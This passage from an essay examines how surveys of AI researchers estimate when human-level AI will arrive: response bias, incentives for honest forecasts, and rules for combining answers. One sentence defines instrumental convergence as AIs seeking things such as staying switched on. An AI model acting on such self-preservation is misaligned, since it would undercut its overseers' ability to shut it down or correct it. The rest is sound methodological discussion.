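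(50% − 7.6%) ÷ 92.4% ≈ 46%,

which would make the median year only a few years later. This excludes one kind of bias, but people can be enthusiastic or afraid without having thought much about the subject.

The appendices compare opinions about risk, but the results are confusing. On a direct question about extinction, people who had thought a lot gave a median of 9%, and people who had thought little gave 5%. On a broader question about good and bad outcomes, both groups gave a median of 5% for extremely bad ones. But another table reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance. That is impossible if the group's median was 5%, so either the tables divide people differently or one of them contains a mistake. This makes the claim that researchers who have thought a lot are more worried weaker than it first appears.

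Other answers make it hard to believe that frightened people dominated the survey. Some 55% of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. And 39% said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 35% said slower progress would.

### How much could non-response matter?

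None of these checks can rule out that researchers who expect human-level AI sooner were more willing to reply, but an example shows how much difference that could make. Suppose 100 of 300 researchers expect it before 2047 and the other 200 expect it later. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, the survey receives 20 answers from each. It would then report that half of researchers expect human-level AI before 2047, when the true share is a third.

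In general, if people with early dates are k times as likely to reply, and the survey finds that they make up a share s, their true share is

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

The table applies this to two results from 2023, the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and the average 18% chance within ten years given by researchers who answered in probabilities. It treats each average as if that share of researchers were certain HLMI would arrive in time and the rest gave it no chance. Real opinions are less extreme, so these are worst cases.

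| How much likelier people with early dates are to reply | HLMI by 2047 | HLMI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 18% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 13% |
| 2 times | 33% | 10% |
| 3 times | 25% | 7% |

If people with early dates were twice as likely to reply, the true median could be as late as the year in which the published forecast reaches 67%. That forecast gives 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110, so the true median would probably fall in the 2070s. A sceptic can therefore argue that non-response alone might have made the published date decades too early. Non-response is less likely to change a decision made now using the ten-year figure. In the earlier example, the government should start its safety programme if the chance is above 4%, and the true figure would fall to 4% only if people with early dates were more than five times as likely to reply.

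In his reply to lilly, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a k as large as three was implausible. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried people were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 20%. But even obvious differences, such as working in a university instead of a company, had changed response rates by a factor of only about 1.5. He expected opinions about a subject that the invitation barely mentioned to matter less than that.

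This is a reasonable argument about fear but a weaker one about dates, because the invitation did mention AI progress. Lilly's main evidence for a larger bias was that two computer science professors she knew had found their colleagues less worried than the survey suggested. Grace asked why that source should be less biased than the survey. It seems unlikely to be, since people choose their friends much less randomly than AI Impacts chose its recipients.

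Christiano also pointed out that non-response matters less for changes over time. If enthusiasts were overrepresented to the same degree in 2022 and 2023, that can't explain why the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Non-response could explain the shift only if the launch of ChatGPT made people who expected HLMI early much more eager to reply.

### What employees of an AI company expect

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

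The staff have a financial interest in AI's success, and people who expect AI to progress quickly are presumably more likely to apply to an AI company. But the staff also have more experience of what AI can do. Among them, 59% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public who use AI at work. Some employees have probably also seen models that the public has not. Money, selection and knowledge would all make the staff expect faster progress, so we can't tell from the gap which is responsible.

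Two other results count against simple self-deception. The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do, and employees who exaggerated in general would probably have exaggerated that too. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found this link about equally strong in the two groups, so the staff were not hiding an unwelcome consequence of their forecasts.

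### Does fear cause early dates?

Even if the people most afraid of AI also tend to expect it soon, as sceptics sometimes say, this doesn't show that fear shortened their estimates. Expecting AI soon may have caused the fear, since a danger is more frightening when it seems close. Or both may have a common cause, since someone impressed by current AI might reasonably conclude that human-level AI is near and that people will struggle to control it.

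Multiplication can produce the same pattern without any emotion. Omar and Ingrid, two invented researchers, both think human-level AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived this century. Omar gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and Ingrid gives it 30%. Omar's overall risk estimate is therefore 18% and Ingrid's is 6%, so Omar looks three times as worried, although they agree about how dangerous the technology would be.

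Greater fear doesn't always go with earlier dates. Kruel's LessWrong readers were more afraid than his researchers but gave later dates, and in the AI Impacts surveys the average chance given to an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and 2023 while the HLMI date moved earlier. Researchers educated in Asia gave early dates and a higher median chance of extinction (10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America), but they also gave higher odds to an extremely good outcome. They seem to expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, which fear alone wouldn't explain.

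Experts' fear of AI is similarly linked to how much they know about AI safety. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Perhaps learning about these ideas makes people worry, or perhaps worried people seek them out.

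To separate the effect of fear from other influences, researchers could show a randomly chosen half of survey respondents a vivid account of an AI disaster before asking everyone when they expect human-level AI. If that half gave earlier dates, fear would be the likely cause, although a few minutes of alarm may not have the same effect as years of worry.

### What a motive can prove

An estimate could be right even if a sceptic proved that fear, enthusiasm or money had motivated it. A roofer who says that a roof will leak this winter earns money if the owner believes her, but her prediction may still be correct.

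A motive does make a statement less informative. Imagine a listener who gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and then hears the head of an AI company say that it will. If company heads would say this 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, the listener's estimate should become

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 31%.

The listener has learned almost nothing and should stay close to 30%. Hype would be a sign that AI is far away only if company heads were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true. That could happen if failing companies boasted more than successful ones, but the many sceptics who treat hype as such a sign need evidence for this.

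Statements that go against their author's interests deserve more weight. AI Impacts depends on funders who worry about advanced AI, yet it has argued that published expert predictions are probably decades too early.

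## How to get honest and well-judged answers

Survey designers can give researchers a reason to answer honestly and carefully, even though they can't remove researchers' hopes and fears about human-level AI. Surveys of AI researchers seldom reward honesty or careful thought. In 2023 Grace and colleagues offered all respondents $50, so they earned the same for a careless guess as for an hour's thought.

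### The Brier score

One remedy is to pay people for accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared distance from what happened. If someone reports a probability r, the penalty is (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Elena, an invented researcher, gives AI a 30% chance of passing a certain test next year, but her employer would like her to say 60%. Her expected penalties are:

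- if she reports 30%: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21
- if she reports 60%: 0.3 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.30

In general, someone who believes b and reports r expects a penalty of

b(1 − b) + (r − b)².

Elena can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper". *Elicitability* (2025) applies the same principle to a drug company that knows more than the agency it reports to. If the agency pays the company 1 minus the squared error, the company earns most by telling the truth.

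Some rules that look just as fair encourage lying. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and x, Elena's expected penalty would be 0.42 if she reported her true estimate of 30%, but only 0.30 if she reported zero.

The Brier score does little to discourage small exaggerations, since reporting 35% would worsen Elena's expected score by only 0.0025. Contests can also weaken the incentive to report honestly by paying only the winners. If everyone believes 30%, a forecaster who reports zero while the others report 30% has a 70% chance of beating them all.

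Even so, paying for accuracy seems to help. In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked people recruited online to predict ten things about the end of that month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). One group competed for $100 prizes for the best Brier scores, while a control group could win $100 only by lottery. The typical competitor was about a fifth of a standard deviation more accurate and spent four minutes longer on the survey. Seventeen superforecasters did better still, so choosing good forecasters may matter more than paying ordinary ones for accuracy. But the superforecasters also spent longer on the questions, typically over two hours compared with about 41 minutes for the competitors.

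### Why nobody can score a forecast for 2050 now

Suppose a survey designer promises to pay Elena in 2050 for a forecast she makes today, with $100 for a perfect score and nothing for the worst. Reporting 60% when she believes 30% would cost her $9 on average. At 5% interest, that loss is equivalent to less than $3 today.

Human-level AI might also change what the money is worth. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee whose firm asks her how likely it is to go bankrupt. She can collect her reward only if the firm survives, so she should say zero whatever she believes. Similarly, if Elena gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050, but thinks that money would then be worth a tenth as much to her, her most profitable report is

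(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

A scheme meant to make her honest would push her forecast far too late. Designers have therefore looked for something they can score sooner.

### Near-term questions tied to the distant one

The designer could instead ask about a crux, like those in the adversarial collaboration. A crux is a question about an early event whose answer would change people's minds about the distant date. The designer can score the answers within months.

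METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions in 2025 on eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer AI. The median expert gave this tripling a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

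They then asked what participants would think if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this one result would remove most of the disagreement. Results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would be much less useful because many participants already expected AI to beat people at those tasks by 2027.

A weakness of the method is that the designer can score Elena's forecast of the early event but not her opinion about what would follow. She might predict every benchmark correctly and still misjudge how much benchmarks matter. Participants in the pilot also disagreed about social upheaval, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year. The median expert gave each of four extreme events more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration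 didn't close that gap.

LEAP's questions about time horizons could serve the same purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute can soon score the forecasts for the end of 2026, and the scores will give some indication of whose predicted dates for eight-hour tasks deserve attention.

### Predicting a panel's verdict

A designer can also reward people for predicting what a panel will conclude later. LEAP did so with its three scenarios for 2030, in the question that *A major flaw* criticised.

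But people who earn money by predicting a panel's verdict also have to predict its mistakes. Suppose Elena thinks human-level AI has a 60% chance of existing by 2040, but expects a cautious panel to recognise it only half the time. She should then give a 30% chance that the panel will say it exists. LEAP's panellists also cast the votes they are predicting, although one vote in a large panel makes little difference.

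### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring lets the designer reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. She divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and judge well can best predict that median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

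Rewarding forecasters for matching one another's estimates works only if they expect one another to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. They would win in each case, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they have to do it too to win the prize.

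Most forecasters presumably also care about being right. In a simple model, someone who minimises a weighted sum of squared distances from the truth and from the other group's forecast will report

f = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of others) / (α + π),

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Suppose Elena's median year is 2035, she expects the others to say 2050, and π is twice α. She reports 2045. If she had no reason to think the others would differ from her, she would simply report 2035. Reciprocal scoring is therefore least reliable for people who know that their opinions are unusual, and a larger prize makes this worse.

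Private knowledge causes a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster on the other team who has found it can safely use it. Large teams don't help an employee of an AI company who has seen a secret model. Nobody on the other team can find out about it, so she would lose money by using some of the best evidence anyone has.

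In the experiment with online participants, another group competed to match the answers of a panel of superforecasters. On the main measure, this group was as accurate as the group competing on Brier scores. On a fuller measure, which also used the ranges people gave, it was slightly less accurate but still better than the control group. Lehmann notes that this didn't really test two groups predicting each other. Participants probably expected superforecasters to be close to the truth, and might have behaved differently if they had been predicting people like themselves.

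In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams, each of a dozen experienced forecasters, predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 people who replied admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

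The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. Their combined median forecast for deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. Two groups that read the same news can make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring rewards them for matching each other even when both are wrong.

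Published surveys create another danger for questions about AI. If the designer asks for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, everyone can look up the published answer, 2047, and expect others to do the same. Lehmann describes this problem in a game where two players score by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should say "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

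*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests using such methods alongside ordinary accuracy scores, and testing how well forecasters predict which explanations others will find insightful. That seems sensible, since good short-term scores would give sceptics and believers a reason to trust each other's judgement.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Researchers who hide unpopular opinions need a reward for not conforming. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, proposed one called the Bayesian truth serum, which gives a high score to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted (Weaver and Prelec, 2013, *Creating truth telling*).

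Suppose a designer asks a thousand researchers whether they expect HLMI before 2040, and what share of the others will say yes. People usually treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. So those who expect HLMI by then might predict that 35% will say yes, while the rest predict 20%. If 30% actually say yes, the average prediction is

0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 20% = 24.5%.

The score for an answer is log(actual share / predicted share), which is about +0.20 for "yes" and −0.08 for "no". (Prelec uses a slightly different average, and adds a reward for predicting the shares accurately.)

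Before the results come in, both kinds of researcher expect to gain by being honest, because each expects their own opinion to be more common than the average prediction. Someone who believes "yes" expects 35% to agree with her and the average prediction to be lower, because she thinks most people hold the other opinion and underestimate how common hers is. Someone who believes "no" expects 80% to agree with him and the average prediction to be about 77%. Rewarding honesty in this way could help with AI timelines, since some researchers may keep quiet about early dates to avoid hype, and others about late dates that would displease their employers.

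The calculation depends on everyone else being honest and on people starting with the same background beliefs. Lehmann notes that in real data people's starting beliefs often differ widely, and that some dishonest strategies are rewarded just as well if everybody adopts them. The method also needs many respondents and a fixed list of answers, so the designer has to divide dates into ranges. Because it rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, a thousand researchers who shared a mistaken belief would have no reason to change it.

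The evidence is thin, because most experimenters told people that honesty would earn them the most money but never explained the scoring. That promise seems to work. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying people for each name they recognised led them to claim more invented names, but the promise removed almost all of this exaggeration. In another experiment, people who weren't given the promise said they would give away 77% of their earnings. Those who were given it said 47%, and those who actually had to give money away gave 44%.

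These results may only show that people believe experimenters. In one experiment Weaver and Prelec made no promise and showed people their scores as they went along. Participants gradually claimed to know fewer invented names, which is weak evidence that the scoring itself works. In a test of a related method, in which people earned money by matching others' reports, players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People who received a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that he couldn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business.

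### Test questions with known answers

A designer can find out whose answers to trust instead of changing how people answer. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the designer knows but they don't. For AI, she might ask them to predict the scores that a developer will publish for its new model next week.

For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Out of 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once.

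The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, stray at least this far from that pattern. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration × information,

and is zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. Here is an example with three invented experts, whose information scores are also invented:

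| Expert | Where the 20 true values fell | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 67% |
| Carla | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Aiko is perfectly calibrated but gives such wide ranges that she tells the designer little. Ben is almost as well calibrated and much more precise. Carla sounds the most knowledgeable, but half of the true values fell outside her ranges, when only a tenth should have.

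Cooke and Abigail Colson tested the model on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Answers weighted this way beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information, because their ranges were narrower. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, so a government that mainly fears being surprised may prefer them.

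Those studies mostly covered established fields with plenty of data. It is unclear whether skill on short-term AI questions carries over to long-term ones. It might, since someone whose one-year ranges are much too narrow is probably overconfident about 2050 too. But a forecaster can do well for a year by extending current trends, while the date of human-level AI may depend on when those trends break.

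Researchers could check whether the people with the best one-year forecasts also make the best five-year forecasts. LEAP began in 2025, so it could provide an early answer around 2030. Researchers would still have to extrapolate a long way, from five-year forecasts to twenty-five-year ones.

Good tests also take time. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and the project that first identified superforecasters needed nine months. By comparison, the AI Impacts survey took about 16 minutes. One shortcut is to score people immediately by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. That could have worked badly for AI in the past few years, because the crowd underestimated progress and such scores would have penalised many of the people who were right.

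METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used another shortcut in their 2025 pilot. They asked participants general-knowledge questions, then compared the AI forecasts of those who did well with the forecasts of those who did badly. Such questions can test how well people recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but not whether they understand AI.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Individual answers also miss what people could learn from one another. But in an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior speaker can sway everyone else. Three established methods try to keep the exchange of information and limit the social pressure:

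| Step | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Each expert answers privately | Each expert researches the question and answers privately | Each expert answers privately |
| Exchange | A moderator circulates the answers and reasons without names | Experts see the answers without names, then discuss them with a facilitator | Experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator |
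| Final answer | Experts revise privately, often several times | Experts revise privately once | The group agrees on one set of probabilities |
| Result | Usually the median | Usually the average | The agreed probabilities |

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". When experts estimate a quantity using IDEA, they give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, which makes it harder to settle on one number and then add a token margin. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts can keep their own opinions but must agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

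Anonymity should be particularly useful for AI timelines because it would let a junior researcher say 2032, or a company employee say 2070, without looking naive or disloyal. But nobody can tell whether an anonymous claim about, say, unreleased models comes from someone who has seen them.

Written reasons give people a better basis for changing their estimates than the majority view does. If a moderator circulates only the numbers, someone with an unusual answer learns that she is in a minority but not why others disagree, and she may move towards the median to fit in. Gene Rowe and George Wright, who study forecasting, found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate.

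Rowe and Wright also reviewed earlier experiments on Delphi. It was more accurate than combining people's first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It beat ordinary discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and questions from almanacs, so they provide little evidence about Delphi's accuracy for forecasts decades ahead.

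Reasons can also show that people are answering different questions. In the 2025 pilot, the experts' written reasons showed that most of them took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. That explains part of the gap between their forecasts of upheaval, and it would not have been visible from the numbers alone. The superforecasters also doubted that even AGI could overcome the physical barriers to changing energy use so quickly.

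Discussion won't necessarily produce agreement. The sceptical and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after eight weeks of discussion. SHELF would have required them to settle on one set of probabilities, which could have hidden the most useful finding, that they understood each other and still disagreed.

### How far has your own field come?

Another way to get well-judged answers is to ask researchers about something they have seen first-hand. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson asked people with twenty years' experience how far their part of AI had come in that time, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human level. Hanson, who was an AI researcher before he became an economist, put his own area at 5–10%.

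If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same speed, the remaining wait is

T/f − T.

With T at twenty years, an estimate of 5% implies another 380 years and one of 10% implies another 180, so a small difference in a rough guess moves the date by two centuries.

Until 2017, Hanson kept asking researchers how far their field had come toward human level in the past 20 years. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. In 2013, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, which at that rate implies another 80 years, but ChatGPT came out nine years later. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had already reached human level twenty years earlier.

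AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the answers Hanson collected from roughly 15 experts with answers to a similar question in its 2016 survey. Counting from 2020, Hanson's answers implied a median wait of 372 years, while the 2016 answers implied 36. Experience seems to explain part of the gap. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with at least twenty years in their field implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years implied 24.

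Veterans may have better judgement, but they are averaging over decades when little happened. Most of the 2016 respondents said progress had sped up, whereas the formula assumes a constant pace. Suppose a field covers 20% of the distance in five years. At the same speed, it needs another twenty years. If its speed doubles at the start of each new five-year period, it covers 40% in the next five years and the last 40% in two and a half more, for a total of seven and a half years.

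Grace and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they projected 19 years from the 2023 answers, compared with the 24 years for HLMI that they got by asking directly. The formula they print is T/f, and they don't mention subtracting the years already worked. If they didn't subtract them, the correct projection would be shorter, perhaps by about five years, the median time respondents had spent in their field.

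It is harder to estimate when human-level AI will arrive from estimates about the typical field. Some fields are goals, such as recognising speech, while others are methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. A method could stay far from human level forever without delaying human-level AI, if another method worked instead.

Asking Hanson's question rather than asking for a date lets designers check the answers for consistency within a year or two. A researcher who says that her field has covered 20% of the distance to human level in five years, at a steady speed, should say about 24% a year later. If she says 35%, either the field has sped up or she has changed her mind about what counts as human level, and the designer can ask her which.

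## How to combine the answers into one date

Even a well-designed survey produces thousands of numbers, and its designers have to choose a rule for turning them into one date. Reasonable rules can give quite different dates for the same answers.

AI Impacts has combined answers the same way since its first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It fits a curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability, averages the curves, and takes the year when the average reaches 50%.

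### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

The curve comes from the gamma distribution. The probability that human-level AI has arrived within t years is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ sᵏ⁻¹ e^(−s/θ) ds,

where k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. If k is a whole number, F(t) is the chance that k breakthroughs have happened by then, when they come one after another at random, on average θ years apart. AI Impacts doesn't assume that AI develops like this. It simply looks for the k and θ that make the curve pass as close as possible to the three answers, by minimising

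(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

Here are the results for three invented respondents in 2026: Kenji, Amara and Ruth, the researcher whose median year is 2056.

| Respondent | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | k | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenji | 2030 | 2036 | 2046 | 2.9 | 3.9 years |
| Ruth | 2031 | 2056 | 2120 | 1.1 | 39 years |
| Amara | 2046 | 2086 | 2166 | 2.1 | 35 years |

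A gamma curve passes within one percentage point of all three people's answers here, but it doesn't fit many real answers as well. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the fitted curve sometimes matches two answers and misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a later arrival from one in 10 to one in 5,000. This happens because the fitting method minimises the sum of squared differences, which counts a step from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than a step from 50% to 60%.

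Adamczewski tried a different measure of error and more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve matters more for working out what a particular person believes.

### Averaging the curves

In the second step, AI Impacts takes everyone's probability for a given year, averages them, and repeats this for every year:

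| Year | Kenji | Ruth | Amara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 50% | 20% | 3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 95% | 42% | 14% | 50% |
| 2056 | 99% | 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 2086 | 100% | 76% | 50% | 75% |

The combined date is therefore 2050. Müller and Bostrom's method, which takes the middle of the three median years, would give 2056. Averaging gives an earlier date because Kenji's probability is nearly 100% by 2050, which offsets Amara's low probability.

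Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used another rule for a survey of machine-learning researchers carried out mainly in 2019. They took the median k and the median θ separately, and drew a curve from those two numbers. They chose this rule because earlier research had found it more accurate and because extreme answers affect it less. With only three people, it can go badly wrong. Amara has both the median k (2.1) and the median θ (35 years), so the combined date would be Amara's, 2086, which is the latest of the three.

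Accidents like that are much less likely with hundreds of respondents. In the 2019 survey, the median rule gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and averaging gave nearly the same year. When Zhang and colleagues applied their rule to AI Impacts' 2016 data, the 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2058. But their curves were steeper, with lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, so the choice of rule affects the chance of human-level AI within ten years more than it affects the 50% date.

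There is a good argument for averaging when somebody has to make a decision. If a government thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right view, it should act on the average probability. The best argument against averaging is that it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, two people say 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely.

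The geometric mean of odds responds much more strongly. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back into a probability. In the same example, the combined figure drops from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Atkinson applied the method to another set of AGI forecasts and got 10%, 50% and 90% years of 2024, 2043 and 2104, which he considered pretty similar to the original results. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the AI Impacts data, because a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability zero, however many people disagree. If he had replaced such answers with 1% or 0.1%, the result would have depended heavily on which he chose.

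He settled on the median probability for each year, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement.

### People who answer "never"

Suppose a fourth respondent, Viktor, replaces Amara and says that human-level AI will never exist. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their calculations. Without Viktor, the average of Kenji's and Ruth's curves reaches 50% in 2040. Including Viktor as a curve that stays at zero moves that date back 17 years, to 2057, and the average never rises above 67%.

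In 2023, AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, which in practice keeps the curve at zero. In 2022 it had used the latest year that any other respondent gave. Grace and colleagues say that the size of the large number made no difference to their 2023 analysis, but it greatly changes the result if you average the waiting times instead of the probabilities. For full automation of labour, the mean wait for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. If everyone else gave ordinary dates, fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers would produce a mean that large.

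A gamma curve also can't represent someone who thinks human-level AI might never arrive. A researcher might say the chance reaches 10% within 30 years and 50% within 100 years, but never reaches 90%. The best-fitting curve matches the first two answers but climbs to practically 100% within a thousand years, so the survey counts the researcher as practically certain that human-level AI will arrive. Zhang and colleagues warn that this probably makes their own curves too steep in the distant future.

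Some people who doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive answer with a huge number. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that several participants in another survey used the comment box to explain that their extreme dates meant "never". The simplest solution is to ask everyone how likely it is that human-level AI will never arrive.

### Dates that depend on a condition

The LEAP experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so quoting 2050 on its own leaves out the 20% chance that AGI arrives in 2100 or later, or never.

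If one person had given all of these answers, their overall probability for any year before 2100 would be

P(AGI by year t) = 0.80 × P(AGI by year t, if it arrives before 2100).

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. If the chance of AGI before 2100 were 67% instead of 80%, the median would be 2065, and if that chance were below 50%, there would be no median year this century.

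But one person didn't give all of these answers. The expert with the middle answer to the first question may not have the middle answer to the second, and the median of several products isn't generally the product of the medians. Consider a panel of three:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
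| Third | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, twice the overall median of 20%. If the first and third experts swapped their answers in the middle column, neither of those medians would change, but the overall median would rise to 50%.

Multiplying medians works if the people who are surest that AGI will arrive this century also expect it soonest, because the same expert is then in the middle on both questions. This seems plausible, so 2057 may not be far off. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by multiplying each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

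The AI Impacts date is conditional too, because respondents had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. For a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent HLMI, the 50% date is the year when the published curve reaches 56% (0.50 ÷ 0.90), which is in the 2050s rather than 2047.

### What to report with the date

A combined forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 can come from ten researchers who each put the chance at 50%, or from five who are certain it will arrive by then and five who are certain it won't. All ten are unsure in the first case, but in the second case five are badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out which five.

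The 2023 answers were close to the second case. Adamczewski found that individual forecasts of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large group near 0% and another near 100%. Opinions about HLMI were less divided but still varied a lot. Among people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but at least 15% of them put the chance at 4% or less, and at least 15% put it at 75% or more.

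The published charts can make researchers seem more united than they are. AI Impacts draws a narrow band around its average curve. It calculates the band by resampling its respondents at random 10,000 times and recomputing the average each time. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it shrinks as more people take part, however much they disagree. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, and he prefers to show the middle half of the curves.

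He also advises against quoting the median year alone, and would instead give the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%. That is better, but a government deciding whether to prepare now also needs the chance of human-level AI within ten years. That figure should be reported with the method used to combine the answers, because the 2023 answers for HLMI gave an average ten-year chance of 18% but a median of 10%.

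A newspaper could report the 2023 survey like this:

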